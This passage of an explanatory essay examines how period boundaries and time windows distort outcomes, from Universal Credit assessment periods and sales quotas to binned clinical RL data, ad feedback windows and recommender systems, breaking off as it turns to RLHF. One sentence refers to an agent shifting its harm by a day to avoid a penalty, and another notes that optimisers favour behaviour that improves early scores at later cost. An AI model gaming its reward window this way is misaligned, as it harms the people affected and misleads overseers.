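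Her reason was that this problem, unlike irregular earnings, is easy to predict, because weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead. A program could check whether someone's payday falls next to a boundary, notice two roughly equal payments in one period and move the second. DWP had amended the regulations many times before without, as she put it, "fatally upsetting the computer". DWP also could not treat the monthly period as an arbitrary legal construct, since it had chosen months largely because about 75% of workers are paid monthly.

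Rose found no evidence that anyone had raised the problem with ministers when they designed the benefit. Slides from a planning workshop in January 2012 estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million benefit payments a year, and recommended paying them early, "much like in work". The slides did not mention how early wages would change the calculation. After the workshop, the minister wanted monthly-paid claimants to be able to align their assessment periods with their paydays, but officials rejected the idea after further work. Unlike Robodebt's planners, who had received warnings about averaging, the designers of this benefit knew that paydays move but apparently never connected this with the boundary between assessment periods.

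The reporting rules included a partial fix. HMRC, the tax authority, told employers who paid early because of a bank holiday to report the normal contractual date. If employers had done so, people with a contractual payday on the last day of the month would have had no problem, but those whose contracts specified the last working day might still have been affected.

The number of people affected is uncertain. The Court of Appeal put it at "possibly 85,000" claimants but noted that the parties had reached no definite conclusion. The Department for Work and Pensions later said the issue applied to less than 1% of working claimants, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020). The court had heard that 6.5 million households would receive the benefit once it was fully introduced, and that about half of them would be in work. 85,000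 would be about 2.6% of those working households.

### The amended rules and who they left out

Since 16 November 2020, officials have been able to move one of two monthly salaries into a different assessment period to keep a regular pattern. Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages* reproduces an example from the official guidance. Ranjeet's periods start on the 28th, which is also his payday. In December 2020 the 28th is a public holiday, so he is paid on the 24th. The official counts this pay in the period that starts on the 28th.

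At first DWP staff made these corrections by hand and relied largely on claimants to report the problem. The Social Security Advisory Committee worried that many people would miss out, and asked for figures, at least twice a year, on how many needed an adjustment and how many got one. The minister replied that the department did not have the data. The correction has been automatic since August 2021, according to *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that represented three of the four women.

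DWP could have moved the boundary instead. Hall, in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, suggested giving affected claimants one short assessment period of about two weeks, so that all their later periods would start well away from payday. DWP already used short periods for another purpose. Moving the boundary would have needed one correction per person instead of several a year, though a new job with a different payday could have brought the problem back.

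The amendment did not apply to earlier periods, but people could still challenge old decisions. The Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) concerned a hospital records assistant paid on the last Wednesday of each month. She claimed on Tuesday 28 January 2020, one day before payday. Two salaries fell in her first period, so she got nothing for it, and the same happened in three later periods that year. The judge held that the old method was already unlawful in her case when DWP made those four decisions. Bank holidays were not the only cause of the problem, since the date of the last Wednesday changes from month to month.

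The new power covers only people with regular monthly pay. People paid every four weeks still normally have one period a year with two payments. Officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee that these workers do not lose an allowance, because every period contains at least one payment. They are right if each payment exceeds the allowance and the award never reaches zero. The year's deductions are then 63% of what remains of annual pay after subtracting twelve allowances, the same as for a monthly-paid worker with the same salary. The drop in benefit after the double payment is still hard to budget for. A tribunal later held that this treatment of four-weekly pay was not unlawful, according to CPAG's summary of the case.

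The benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits, is harder on people paid every four weeks. In 2020 a household escaped the cap in any month when it earned at least £604, the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. A person who worked exactly those hours received about £558 every four weeks, since a four-week payment is 12/13 of a monthly one. She therefore fell short in 11 periods out of 12, although she worked the required hours all year. A High Court judge declared this irrational in July 2020, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Pantellerisco & others –v- The Secretary Of State for Work and Pensions* (2021) records. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in October 2021, according to Hall, in *UC*. The rules may therefore ignore a four-weekly pay cycle, although the courts have treated the effect of a shifting monthly payday as irrational.

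### Moving events across the boundary

Claimants tried to work around the boundaries. Woods closed her claim, hoping to start a new one with different dates, but a new claim within six months kept the old dates. She was reluctant to accept a promotion because two of the higher salaries in one period would have left her with no award. She wanted to become an occupational therapist, which required experience in the National Health Service, but the service paid on the last working day of the month. Instead, she became a secretary at a livestock auction that agreed to pay her in the first week of the month, although this set her career back somewhat.

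People who respond to a boundary this way usually have more to gain than Woods did. Suppose a salesperson gets a £1,000 bonus for each quarter in which she makes at least ten sales. She can persuade some customers to sign a little earlier or later.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Quota bonuses | Flat commission of £100 a sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good half-year, natural timing | 8 | 12 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
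| Two sales brought forward | 10 | 10 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Poor half-year, natural timing | 6 | 7 | £0 | £1,300 |
| Three sales held back | 3 | 10 | £1,000 | £1,300 |

She gains by hurrying customers in the good half-year and delaying them in the poor one. Either way, the company pays an extra bonus without selling any more. If each sale is worth £5,000 and she offers 10% off to get two customers to sign in March instead of April, the discounts cost the company another £1,000. The agent in the eight-day example shifted its harm by a day for the same reason, except that it was avoiding a penalty rather than earning a bonus.

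In general, let b(q) be the pay for a period with total q. If she moves an amount x from the second period to the first, her pay changes by

[b(q₁ + x) − b(q₁)] − [b(q₂) − b(q₂ − x)].

The first bracket is what the moved sales earn in their new period, and the second is what they would have earned in their old one. With a flat commission, both equal the commission rate times x, so moving sales gains her nothing. With any other rule, moving sales earns her more at some totals.

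The commission rule determines whether salespeople bunch their sales into one quarter or spread them out. Many sales plans have accelerators, which raise the commission rate once a quarter's total passes some level. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first £100,000 and 10% above that. Somebody who sells £100,000 in each of two quarters earns £10,000, but somebody who sells all £200,000 in one quarter earns £15,000. Accelerators therefore encourage bunching. A cap on commission encourages people to spread sales out, because a sale above the cap earns nothing but could earn commission if delayed until the next quarter.

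A flat commission rate removes the incentive to move sales between periods only if the rate stays the same in both periods and the employee expects to be there to collect the commission. An employee who plans to resign in March has a reason to bring April's sales forward under any commission plan.

### When linear pay is best

A flat rate prevents this kind of gaming. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which it is also the best way to pay someone. In the model, an employee works over a stretch of time while totals such as revenue and costs build up, partly through effort and partly through luck. The employer sees only the totals. The best contract is linear in those totals, even though the employer is free to choose any other shape.

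The result depends on four assumptions, which Edmans and Gabaix (2011), in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list:

- The employee has exponential utility, which means that her attitude to a gamble of a given size does not depend on how much money she has.
- The cost of her effort is equivalent to a sum of money.
- Luck follows a normal distribution.
- Time is continuous, so she can adjust her effort at any moment.

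Under these assumptions, the employee faces the same task and the same uncertainty, with the same attitude to risk, whatever has happened so far. The best incentive is therefore the same at every moment, which amounts to paying her a constant rate on the total. If her pay instead depended on reaching a threshold, she would work hard when the total was close to it and ease off when it was out of reach or already passed.

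A threshold can seem excellent until one considers how people respond to it during the period. The economist James Mirrlees showed that an employer could get close to the ideal outcome by punishing very rare failures very severely. But Holmstrom (2018) notes in lecture slides that the dynamic version of this scheme "invites gaming". An employee who is safely above the punishment level by November can relax in December, and one who is certain to fall below it loses nothing more by doing even worse.

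The four assumptions are strong. For example, few people are as willing to risk £10,000 when they are poor as when they are rich. *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* (Hemmer, 2017) uses different preferences and finds that the best contract adds a convex part to the linear one. But the assumptions are needed only to show that linear pay is the best contract. Under a flat commission, the salesperson in the table gains nothing by moving sales, whatever her attitude to risk. An employer might therefore prefer a flat rate where timing is easy to manipulate, even though another contract would motivate people better if timing were fixed.

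There is also a way to have curved pay without creating boundaries inside the contract. Edmans and Gabaix derive a contract for a model with several periods, in which the employee knows that period's luck before choosing her effort. Her pay is

c = v⁻¹(g′(a₁)r₁ + … + g′(a_T)r_T + K)

where r_t is the result in period t, a_t is the effort the employer wants, g′ is the extra cost of a little more effort, v describes how she values money and K is a constant. Pay can curve upwards or downwards, depending on v. But if the employer wants the same effort in every period, each result has the same weight, and moving a sale from one period to another leaves the sum unchanged. The curve applies once, to the whole contract, so the only boundary worth exploiting is the end of the contract. A quarterly quota applies its curve four times a year and creates a new boundary each time.

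### What firms and training agencies did

If people change the timing of sales to suit their pay, company sales should follow the company's own financial year as well as the seasons. Paul Oyer tested this in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998), using manufacturers whose financial years end in different months. The variation matters because a toy maker whose year ends in December would sell more in its final quarter anyway. After allowing for ordinary seasonal patterns, Oyer found that sales tended to be higher at the end of the financial year and lower at the start than in the middle. The study used company-wide sales and did not observe individual pay plans or deals, so the pattern could come from salespeople moving orders or from salespeople working harder as the deadline approaches and then resting.

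In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin examined individual deals at a large business software vendor with accelerating commissions. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit their own commission. Larkin estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue, and found that a deliberate policy of charging customers different prices did not explain it. This is stronger evidence of gaming than the seasonal pattern because it connects a deal's price to what the salesperson stood to gain from its timing. But it comes from one company in an industry where deals are large and prices negotiable, so the cost elsewhere could be much lower.

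Public agencies have also used paperwork to move results from one period to another. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied a US federal job-training programme in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004). Local agencies received awards based on results such as how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme. A trainee counted in the year the agency formally ended their enrolment, and agencies had some freedom over that date. An agency just above its target could hold an unemployed trainee over to the next year, while one with no hope of reaching its target could report all its unemployed trainees that year.

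Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports to increase their awards, and that this made the training less effective. Changing the date on a form therefore harmed trainees, as well as earning agencies awards they didn't deserve.

### How far back Medicaid looks

The next large programme to face these choices is Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, introduces a work requirement for many adults on Medicaid from January 2027. Each month, those who are not exempt must generally do 80 hours of work, study or community service, or earn at least what 80 hours would pay at the federal minimum wage. For new applicants, each state decides whether to check the one, two or three months before the month of application, and an applicant must meet the requirement in every month checked.

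A hypothetical warehouse worker works 100 hours in January, 60 in February and 100 in March, and neither her income nor any other activity qualifies her. If she applies in April, she qualifies in a state that checks one month but fails in a state that checks two or three. If she applies in March, she fails in every state. As in Universal Credit, the date of the application sets the boundary. In a state that checks three months, she would have to wait until June for February to drop out of the window, and she may be uninsured until then.

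The effect of a longer look-back depends on whether people's bad months are scattered or clustered. If everyone had an independent 90% chance of meeting the requirement each month, 90% of applicants would pass a one-month check but only about 73% would pass a three-month check. If the bad months came in long spells instead, most people who failed one check would also fail the other, and the gap would be much smaller. An estimate based only on average hours of work would miss this difference.

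For people already enrolled, states still choose how many months a person must meet the requirement between eligibility checks, but those months need not be consecutive. With checks every six months, the warehouse worker could satisfy a three-month requirement despite a bad February. Seasonal workers can instead use their average income over the previous six months, which must be at least $580 a month at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A fruit picker who earned $1,800 in each of two months and nothing in the other four would average $600 and qualify. If she applied a month later, with no new earnings and one of the paid months now outside the six-month window, her average would be $300 and she would not qualify.

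## Time bins in the data a system is trained on

In the benefit rules above, windows determined what people received. Windows also affect what a system learns from past records about the results of its actions. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning methods need one row of data per time step. Engineers usually solve this by binning, which replaces the original records with one record per fixed interval.

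### From a patient's chart to a table

To bin a chart, an engineer chooses a starting time and an interval, then averages the readings and treatments in each interval. The engineer then pairs each treatment with the readings that supposedly prompted it. The recommended practice is to use readings from the previous interval, because those from the same interval may already reflect the treatment.

A hypothetical patient has been receiving 2 units of insulin an hour since 08:00. A normal glucose level is between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L.

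| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 09:30 | Glucose 6.8 |
| 11:15 | Glucose 7.2 |
| 12:46 | Glucose 14.0 |
| 13:00 | Nurse raises insulin to 6 units an hour |
| 14:52 | Glucose 3.6 |
| 15:00 | Nurse stops the insulin |
| 15:40 | Glucose 6.4 |

With four-hour bins that start at 08:00, glucose averages 7.0 in the morning and 8.0 in the afternoon. The insulin rate averages 3.5 in the afternoon (one hour at 2, two hours at 6 and one at zero). The training data therefore show a patient with a glucose of 7.0 whose insulin went up from 2 to 3.5 units and whose glucose then rose to 8.0, as though insulin raises glucose.

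Binning has introduced three errors. The 14.0 reading led the nurse to raise the insulin, but it now counts as part of the result of that decision. The normal average hides the two dangerous readings, 14.0 and 3.6. Two opposite decisions now appear as one mild increase, to a rate that nobody set.

Pairing the insulin with glucose from the same bin would not help much. The 8.0 would then count as the reason for the treatment, although it includes two readings taken after the nurse raised the dose.

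The result also depends on when the bins start. Suppose they start at 09:00 and nothing else happens before 17:00. Average glucose is now 9.3 in the first bin, insulin rises from 2 to 3 units, and average glucose in the next bin is 5.0. With the bins moved by one hour, insulin seems to lower glucose rather than raise it.

A straight-line rule would have prevented most of the timing problems in the benefits cases, but the data can still link a result to the wrong action even if the system's reward is a plain sum.

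### Why a model can learn the opposite effect

Doctors give more insulin to patients with high glucose, so high doses and high readings occur together even though insulin lowers glucose. This is an example of confounding, in which something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A model can correct for it if the data include what the doctor knew at the time, but binning removes some of that information.

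Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed this with a simulated spring. A simulated operator could act on the spring at any step and was more likely to do so when recent readings were low. Only about one step in five produced a reading. Schulam and Saria averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps, then fitted models to estimate the effects of the action. With windows of 20 and 25 steps, the models got the direction of one of the two effects wrong.

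When the operator ignored the readings, every model was accurate, whatever the window. So averaging reduced accuracy only when the operator had used the details it removed. A continuous-time model, which used each reading at its actual time, was accurate in both cases.

This was a fairly easy test because the models already had the correct equations for the spring and had to estimate only the effect of the action. The data also kept every action separate, so the error came entirely from averaging the readings. Hospital data usually merge the treatments as well as averaging the readings.

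### How common binning is in medical research

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from the previous decade. All used offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a treatment policy from existing records without trying anything on patients. In 43 of the studies, researchers resampled the data to fixed intervals. Of the other seven, three had regular data already, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, modelled the real gaps between decisions.

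In research on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the usual interval is four hours. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, traced this to an influential 2018 system called the AI Clinician. Of the 13 studies they list, 11 used four-hour steps, including one that also tried one-hour steps. Most researchers seem to have adopted the interval by default, along with the rest of the set-up.

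To see what binning does to real records, Frost and colleagues took 19,449 periods of insulin treatment from a US intensive-care database, covering 12,238 patients. They looked for cases where staff seemed to react to a reading, by increasing insulin after high glucose or by reducing or stopping it after low glucose. They found 39,342 pairs involving high glucose, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 involving low glucose, with a median delay of 8 minutes. (The invented nurse above has the same delays.)

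They then grouped the records into bins of one, two, three and four hours. In over 70% of pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same bin, which reverses their order when the data pair each treatment with the previous bin's readings. The share was high even with one-hour bins and rose with wider ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose behind normal values, and many bins merged two or more insulin changes.

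The share of reversals is high because the delay between reading and response is short relative to the bins. If a response comes d minutes after a reading and the bins are w minutes wide, a randomly placed boundary separates the two with probability d/w, as long as d is less than w. With a delay of 14 minutes, the chance that both fall in the same bin is 77% for one-hour bins and 94% for four-hour bins. The problem is therefore worst when staff respond fastest, which is usually when the patient is in most danger.

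### The trial on virtual patients

A distorted table does not necessarily produce a bad policy, so Frost and colleagues trained systems on one and tested the results. They used a diabetes simulator that the US drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal tests before trials in people. Its 30 virtual patients were 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. They used 18 for training, six for checking progress during training and six for the final test.

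The simulator runs in ten-minute steps, and the researchers made the time between insulin decisions vary at random from ten minutes to two hours. They first trained an agent to play the part of a competent but imperfect doctor, and recorded ten million steps of its treatment. They then prepared this record in several ways:

- The unprocessed version kept each decision with its real duration.
- The interpolated version treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions.
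- Two binned versions averaged readings and doses, and summed rewards, over two or four hours.

The researchers trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each version of the dataset, then let the resulting agents treat the test patients. Behavioural cloning copies the doctor's recorded treatments. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on the doctor's choices while staying close to the treatments in the data.

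The two Q-learning methods did best with the unprocessed data and clearly beat the recorded doctor. Performance fell with interpolation, fell further with two-hour bins, and was lowest with four-hour bins, up to 60% below the unprocessed result. Every algorithm trained on four-hour bins did worse than the doctor whose data it was trained on. When behavioural cloning was trained on binned data, nearly all its episodes ended early because glucose reached an extreme level. Results were similar in a simple game in which an agent has to avoid lava.

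Binning also changes how fast training discounts later rewards in real time, but this cannot explain the whole decline, because behavioural cloning does not use rewards and its performance also fell below the doctor's.

Before the agents treated anyone, Frost and colleagues also estimated how well the agents would do. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model on recorded data to predict the total reward a policy will earn. The predictions were fairly accurate for the unprocessed and interpolated data. For the binned data, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the agents achieved. The agents had probably found treatments that worked well only in the distorted table, and the evaluation relied on a table with the same distortions.

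This may be the more worrying result, because a research team could start a human trial based on such an estimate. Of the 50 studies in the review, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data and 43 resampled their data, so at least 38 did both. Frost and colleagues tested only one evaluation method, so other methods may be more or less prone to the error.

### Keeping the real intervals

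Frost and colleagues recommend leaving decisions at their real times and using a model that allows for uneven gaps. The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, treats each decision as lasting one step. In a semi-Markov decision process, each decision has its own duration. When an algorithm estimates the value of a decision, it aims for

r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where r is the (discounted) reward collected while the decision was in force, Δt is how many steps it lasted, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the estimated value of the patient's state at the next decision. An hour-long infusion is then one decision with Δt = 6. It does not become six decisions, or a quarter of a four-hour average.

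The agents trained this way also did best in a version of the simulator with a decision every ten minutes, so their advantage did not depend on the test having the same irregular gaps as training.

The 60% figure may not apply directly to hospitals. The simulator provides only a few measurements, so losing detail from one of them may matter more than it would with a full patient chart. Every four-hour bin also merged at least two decisions, because no decision lasted more than two hours. Four-hour bins might do less harm where doctors change a treatment once or twice a day.

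However, the time between decisions in the simulator did not depend on the patient's condition. Real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the timing of their decisions carries information that bins would also destroy. Frost and colleagues also note that they tested only model-free algorithms, which learn the value of actions without modeling how patients respond, and that they studied irregular decisions but not irregular measurements.

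### What finer bins cost

Shorter bins reverse fewer pairs and hide fewer extremes, but they create other problems. The interpolated data in the virtual trial had ten-minute steps, the finest possible, and most agents trained on them still failed to beat the recorded doctor. Those agents had learned to expect a chance to change the dose at every step, but in the irregular simulator a dose might stay in force for two hours. They also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors compounded because interpolation had split a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, each of which could move the patient into a condition missing from the data, where further mistakes were more likely.

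More steps also make it harder to evaluate a policy from old records. Sun and Tang relied mainly on a method that gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Each patient's weight is the product of one factor per decision. If every factor were 1.1, a 40-hour stay would have a weight of about 2.6 with four-hour steps, but about 45 with one-hour steps. A few patients can then dominate the estimate. The test set had roughly 2,750 patients. When Sun and Tang tested a one-hour policy on eight-hour data, the result was about as reliable as one from 341 equally weighted patients. On one-hour data, it was about as reliable as one from 48.

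Finer bins also contain fewer readings, so their averages are noisier and many bins are empty. If nurses measure glucose every three hours, two out of three hourly bins have no reading. Engineers often fill the empty bins with the last known value, which makes a patient nobody has checked look like one whose glucose stayed constant.

Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. In one of their two training set-ups, policies learned with one- and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, but the advantage was small. Estimated scores in that set-up ranged from about 91 to 98, where 100 would mean every patient survived, and the margins of error mostly overlapped. Doctors scored 94. There was no consistent trend in the other set-up.

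All these scores came from binned historical records, so they may contain the kind of error that Frost and colleagues found. I would not treat the study as strong evidence for any particular interval. It does show that the choice of interval affects both the policy and its score, even when the reward depends only on whether the patient survives.

### Patterns that averaging creates

Averaging can also produce a pattern in data that have none. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random shock, so past changes give no information about the next. *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) showed that averaging the series over successive periods makes each change in the average correlated with the one before it.

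The simplest case uses averages of two values. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the shocks, then

- the change from the first average to the second is (e₂ + 2e₃ + e₄)/2
- the change from the second to the third is (e₄ + 2e₅ + e₆)/2.

Both contain e₄, so they tend to move together. Their covariance is a quarter of a single shock's variance, and each change has a variance of six quarters, so the correlation is 1/6. For averages of m values, it is

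(m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

which is about 0.24 for weekly averages of five daily prices and approaches 1/4 as m grows. A trading system trained on weekly averages could therefore learn that rises tend to follow rises, even if daily prices move completely at random. It could not profit from this, because by the time a weekly average is known, the price has already made the part of the move that was predictable.

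The false correlation arises because early shocks affect more of the values in an average than late ones do. In a daily average of hourly values, a shock in the first hour has 24 times the weight of one in the last, according to a teaching page from San José State University. The page suggests using the value at a fixed point in each period instead. That removes the false correlation, but it would miss any glucose spike between those points.

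Inferring causes from time series poses similar problems. In Granger analysis, a standard method, researchers check whether past values of one series help to predict another. If insulin acts within an hour or two and the data are daily, the dose and its effect fall in the same row, and yesterday's dose may predict nothing. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) describes how Granger analysis is sensitive to temporal aggregation. It also describes a partial solution for linear processes averaged over many points, where methods that look for causes within the same row can still recover meaningful relationships.

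*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies measurements that pool many cells. It proves that causal relations are guaranteed to be recoverable from the pooled data only if the relations are linear and the pooling is also linear, such as a sum or mean. Averaging a worker's income gave the correct benefit under much the same condition. The proof assumes that cells are independent. A patient's state in one hour depends on the hour before, so causal relations are unlikely to be easier to recover from time series.

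### Labels that cover a long period

Developers also average the label, the answer that a model learns to predict. For example, a clinical score may cover a month of symptoms, while the model's input is a single interview. Zhang (2026), in *The Label Defines the Timescale*, shows that the length of time a label covers determines whether the model mainly learns differences between people or changes within each person.

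Zhang divides a person's condition at any moment into a stable trait, such as a general tendency to anxiety, and a passing state, such as a bad day. Let α be the trait's share of the variation between moments, and let τ be roughly how long a state lasts. If the label is the average over a period T that is much longer than τ, its variance is approximately

α + 2(1 − α)τ/T

The variation due to the trait stays constant as the window grows, while the variation due to the state shrinks because good and bad days cancel out. With α at 0.35 and states that last about a day, passing states account for about a quarter of the variation in a 10-day label, but less than 4% in a 100-day label.

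Suppose a hospital wants a system that notices when patients are getting worse, but trains it on symptoms averaged over 100 days. The system can score well by recognising which patients are usually ill, even if it hardly responds to change. A larger model would not fix this problem.

More data help only if they cover more time. If α is 0.35 and measurement noise is as large as the variation between moments, then by Zhang's formula, eight measurements in one sitting explain 31% of the variation in the trait, while eight on well-separated occasions explain 63%. The difference is greater for temporary states. In a simulation with no stable trait, the label was the fraction of time spent above a threshold. Taking 64 measurements at one moment could explain at most about 10% of the label's variation, while spreading 64 over the period could explain 81%.

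Zhang tested the formulas on simulated data that met their assumptions, including normally distributed traits and states, so the size of the effect in real datasets is still unknown. Developers could estimate the stable share by measuring the same people only twice, far enough apart for passing states to have faded. They would usually need to measure at least some people much more often to find out how much a model could learn about the passing states.

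## How long feedback is collected before it counts

A developer who trains a system on the consequences of its actions cannot wait indefinitely for them. The feedback window is the time after an action during which its consequences can still affect the training signal. A purchase, complaint or cancelled subscription that comes after the window has no effect on that signal.

### Purchases that come too late

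Advertising companies train models to predict whether someone who clicks on an ad will buy something, which they call a conversion. Some buyers take days. Yasui and Fujita (2020) explain in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* that a click whose purchase has not happened yet enters the training data as a failure. Alibaba counts purchases within a one-day window for some kinds of advertising and a seven-day window for others, according to *Real Negatives Matter* (2021).

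For two hypothetical ads, the delay between click and purchase follows an exponential distribution, so purchases are most frequent right after the click and become less frequent over time.

| Ad | Eventually buy | Average delay | Buy within 1 day | Buy within 7 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone cases | 4% | 12 hours | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Sofas | 6% | 5 days | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The phone-case ad looks about three times as good as the sofa ad with a one-day window, but the sofa ad is slightly ahead with a seven-day window. A system that chooses ads by predicted conversions would show different ads depending on the window, even though the customers are the same.

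*Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) credits Olivier Chapelle, whose model dates from 2014, with first emphasising this problem. Chapelle combined a prediction of whether a click will lead to a purchase with a second prediction of how long the purchase will take. If p is the chance of an eventual purchase and d is the average delay, then the chance that a click with no purchase after t days will still lead to one is

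p·e^(−t/d) / (1 − p + p·e^(−t/d))

For the sofa ad, the chance that a click with no purchase yet will still lead to one is 5.0% after one day, close to the original 6%, and 0.1% after 20 days. The program can therefore treat a day-old click as undecided and a 20-day-old click as a near-certain failure, without a fixed cut-off. The method assumes delays follow the same pattern as before, but a discount could easily change how long people hesitate.

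### Gains that turn into losses

A longer window can only add purchases, so a short one at worst undervalues slow buyers. An action with an early gain and a later loss is harder to handle because the window's length can determine whether the action's measured value is positive or negative.

Suppose a change to an app makes people spend four extra minutes a day on it for 30 days. They then tire of it and spend one minute a day less than they would have without the change. The total effect is +120 minutes over the first 30 days, falls to zero on day 150, and is −30 minutes over 180 days. The result also depends on the aggregation rule. If the company counts only the most recent seven days, the result turns negative on day 36, almost four months before the running total does.

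In the short term, more ads on a page usually bring more clicks, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising team measured this learning. An ordinary experiment that ran for months could not isolate it, because seasons and software updates altered the immediate effect of the ads by more than people's habits changed.

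They solved this by showing both groups identical ads after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference in how readily people clicked had to come from what they had seen before. To track the change during the experiment, the team also gave the new treatment each day to a new random sample of people who normally saw the old version. Each day's sample and the long-term group saw the same kind of page and differed only in what they had seen on earlier days.

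*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on ads drifted towards a new level over studies that usually lasted about three months, and that the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on drove the change. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team reported was good for both users and the business. Showing more ads can eventually reduce total clicks. If 20% more ads bring 12% more clicks at first, but people then become 15% less likely to click, clicks end up at 1.12 × 0.85 = 0.95 of their original level.

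Other platforms have found similar reversals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the notification experiment in the table below, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the other two.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
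| Facebook removed some quality terms, such as one against clickbait, from its ranking for a test group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

Companies typically run an experiment for a week or two before deciding whether to launch a feature. In all three cases, a company that cared only about activity would probably have made the wrong decision.

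Changing the label can sometimes help without a longer wait for feedback. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that selected notifications by how much each would change a person's behaviour, whereas an earlier model used the chance of a click. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

### How common reversals are

Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not regard reversals as a common problem and thought the public literature exaggerates them because a reversal makes a more interesting story. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became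 significant in the opposite direction.

This is good evidence that a short window is long enough for most product changes, but Netflix's comparison stopped at two months, and the Facebook results in the table took longer to emerge. Reversals also cluster in certain kinds of changes, and the experts named changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments.

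A learning system might encounter reversals more often than a product team does. The 95% figure describes changes that people thought worth testing. When a system searches thousands of possible behaviours for the one that scores best within the window, nobody screens them first, and behaviour that improves early results by worsening later ones will tend to score well. No experiment in either paper measures how large this effect is.

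### Why slow dissatisfaction is hard to detect

Keeping records for longer does not guarantee that a system will learn from them. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi et al., 2019) shows why, using a small model of a recommender system that can offer two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but makes people less satisfied with the service, while "Kale" is duller but makes them more satisfied.

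The user's accumulated experience p changes with each recommendation, and satisfaction s depends on it:

p ← 0.9p + 1 after Kale, or 0.9p − 1 after Choc

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))

Average engagement is 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale, where s is the user's satisfaction. A user who has only ever seen Kale has p = 10 and s = 0.92, so another Kale item would produce engagement of about 1.8, while one Choc item would produce 7.4. But if the system recommends only Choc, satisfaction falls to 0.08 and engagement to 0.6, a third of what constant Kale would produce. The best policy is to offer Choc when satisfaction is high and Kale when it is low.

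To learn this, the system has to detect the effect of a single Choc item, which lowers satisfaction from 0.92 to 0.88. Real systems cannot observe satisfaction directly, so in one test the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, about seven times that drop. The estimated values of Choc and Kale then became almost indistinguishable at most levels of satisfaction, and the system learned very poor policies.

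Their remedy was to make the system repeat each choice several times before reconsidering. Five Choc items in a row lower satisfaction by 0.31, which is about as large as the errors. In simulations, holding each choice fixed for a few steps nearly doubled performance in some settings. Mladenov and colleagues also proved that the loss from being unable to switch is at most

2kL / (1 − γ)

where k is the number of repetitions, γ is the discount factor and L limits how much the value of a choice can change in one step.

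Coarser time steps helped here but did great damage in the insulin records. Satisfaction changes slowly compared with a block of five recommendations, so the system has little to react to within a block, whereas glucose can become dangerous within a single four-hour bin. The simulated user is very simple, however. In real recommender systems the relevant period may span tens of thousands of interactions, so a block of five would be far too short.

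### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high predicted ratings. People usually judge an answer right after reading it, before acting on it.

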